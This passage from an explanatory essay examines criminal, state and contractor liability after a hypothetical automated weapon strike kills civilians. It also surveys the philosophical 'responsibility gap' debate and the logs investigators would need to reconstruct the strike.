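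The official who set the value of ammunition trucks at 7 may have caused the strike without committing a crime. Ammunition trucks are valuable targets, and ranking them above a mortar is a normal military judgement. The official might be criminally liable if they had deleted the penalty for hitting civilian trucks after reading that the software often confused them with ammunition trucks. Even then, a prosecutor would need to show what the official had understood, which is hard to prove from a spreadsheet of values.

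The strongest criminal case would be against a commander who knew the error rate. If he had read in a report that half of the targets the software nominated over farmland were wrong, activating it for twelve hours without review would look like an indiscriminate attack. He would then be criminally responsible for his own act, so a court would not need the doctrine of command responsibility.

In international criminal law, command responsibility depends on crimes by subordinates, so it is narrower than the common idea that the officer in charge must answer for everything, which people often use the term to mean. A program is not a subordinate that can commit a crime, so if no soldier in the drone unit committed one, the doctrine does not apply, however poorly the commander ran the unit. It would become relevant if soldiers kept reactivating the system after seeing it kill civilians and the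 commander did nothing.

State responsibility is simpler to establish than individual guilt because international law attributes the conduct of armed forces to their state. The farmer's relatives would not have to find a guilty individual, but somebody would still have to show a breach, such as a failure to take feasible precautions, and the state could reply that its forces had made a reasonable mistake. Finding a court is the larger problem. Foreign courts usually grant states immunity, and the International Court of Justice hears cases only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. The relatives may depend on their own government to press the claim, or on the state to make a voluntary payment without admitting liability.

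American law protects military suppliers well, so the software company is harder to sue than it looks. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company that hid its test results over snow would lose that protection. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner sued the government and makers of the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims, largely because the shooting was part of combat.

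All five parties can therefore have contributed to two deaths without anybody being convicted or paying damages.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers described this problem before any army had such a chain. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over what it does. A machine that learns can change its behaviour in ways neither its maker nor its operator could predict, so society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

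Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He asked who could justly be blamed if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they did not choose this one. The commander did not choose it either, and if the weapon's decisions are truly its own, holding the commander responsible punishes them for another agent's choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

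Sparrow's argument depends heavily on how autonomous the weapon is. He was writing about machines that decide for their own reasons. The chain in the farm example applies a fixed threshold to a label and multiplies a value by a probability, so the people who chose those numbers have much more influence than his argument allows. Matthias's argument applies better, because the recogniser learned from examples and nobody can list in advance every object it will mistake for a military truck.

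The usual reply is that commanders can take responsibility for a known risk without predicting each result. An officer who fires an unguided shell doesn't know exactly where it will land but can know how widely such shells scatter. Similarly, a commander who activates a recogniser with a measured false-alarm rate accepts that some of the targets it nominates will be wrong. This answers much of Matthias's worry if the recogniser was tested in a place and season similar to those in which the gun fires.

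Another proposal is an *advance directive*, a written order that defines what the system may attack and names the person who accepts responsibility for the consequences. *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) defends a version in which a sufficiently senior person voluntarily agrees beforehand to answer for what the machine does. Investigators would at least know whom to question, and an officer who must sign may scrutinize the system's tests more closely.

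A person who signs an advance directive can be held liable for an error they did not cause. If the supplier concealed a fault, punishing an officer who signed in good faith would be unjust. Generals might also get captains to sign in their place. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure elsewhere in the system. An advance directive should therefore bind the person with the power to refuse deployment, and it should lapse when the software or the area changes.

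Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, proposed in *War Torts* (2016) that states should pay for serious violations of IHL by autonomous weapons even if no individual acted with criminal intent. This would help the farmer's relatives most, because they would not need to work out whether the official, the company or the commander made the decisive mistake. It would also give the state a financial reason to test the software. But it would not satisfy Sparrow, who wanted a person to be held responsible for the death, and the payments might be too small to influence a rich country at war.

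Gaps in responsibility also arise without autonomous weapons. People approved the attack on the school in Minab, and months later nobody had been publicly held accountable. Criminal law leaves many honest mistakes unpunished, whether a person or a program makes them. Automation worsens the problem by dividing one decision among people who act weeks apart and never speak to each other.

The December 2025 draft stated that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", a principle that Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) welcomed. The principle is good, but it does not establish which people are responsible. More usefully, the draft also asked for a responsible chain of human command, training that explains the system's limits, and internal mechanisms for investigating incidents.

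### Records an investigator would need

With good records, an investigator could reconstruct most of the farm strike even if nobody remembered it clearly.

| Question | Records |
|---|---|
| What did the drone see? | Original video, with times, the drone's position and the state of its satellite navigation |
| Why did the software call the trucks military? | Software version, label, confidence score and threshold |
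| Why the trucks and not the mortar? | Every candidate target, the values and penalties, and who last changed them |
| What checks took place? | The lists of protected sites and friendly positions in use at that minute |
| Could anyone have stopped it? | Each operator's screen, the state of the radio link, and stop orders with times of sending and arrival |
| Where did the gun aim? | The coordinates at every handover, the gun's position and the direction of its barrel |
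| What did the commander know? | The activation order, test reports, earlier mistakes and rejected nominations |

The drone's and gun's clocks have to agree, because if the drone's runs ten seconds ahead, the logs may not show whether a stop order arrived before the shot. The investigator also needs a copy of the exact software, as well as its output, to rerun the mission with one thing changed. If the program attacks the trucks when the score is set to 7 points but attacks the mortar when it is set to 6, that would show that the official's edit caused the change of target, but not that the official was guilty.

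Storing the video is manageable. At 5 megabits a second, the minute before and the minute after each nomination together take up about 75 megabytes, so 110 nominations an hour would need roughly 8 gigabytes. Getting the video off the drone is harder, because jamming can block the transmission, and if the enemy then shoots the drone down, the original recording is lost too. The server should at least keep the frames it used to label the target.

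Under guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026, Pentagon teams must already record the models, versions and significant datasets they use when AI generates or tests their software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Such a record could help an investigator trace a faulty component. It would not show what an operator saw while using a weapon, because the guidance covers only software development.

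An army would normally control all of these logs, including any that incriminate its own officers. Sending copies automatically to an inspector outside the chain of command would make the logs harder to alter or lose. Armies can reasonably object that an enemy who stole the copies would learn which objects the system attacks and how close to a farmhouse a target must be for the system to hold fire.
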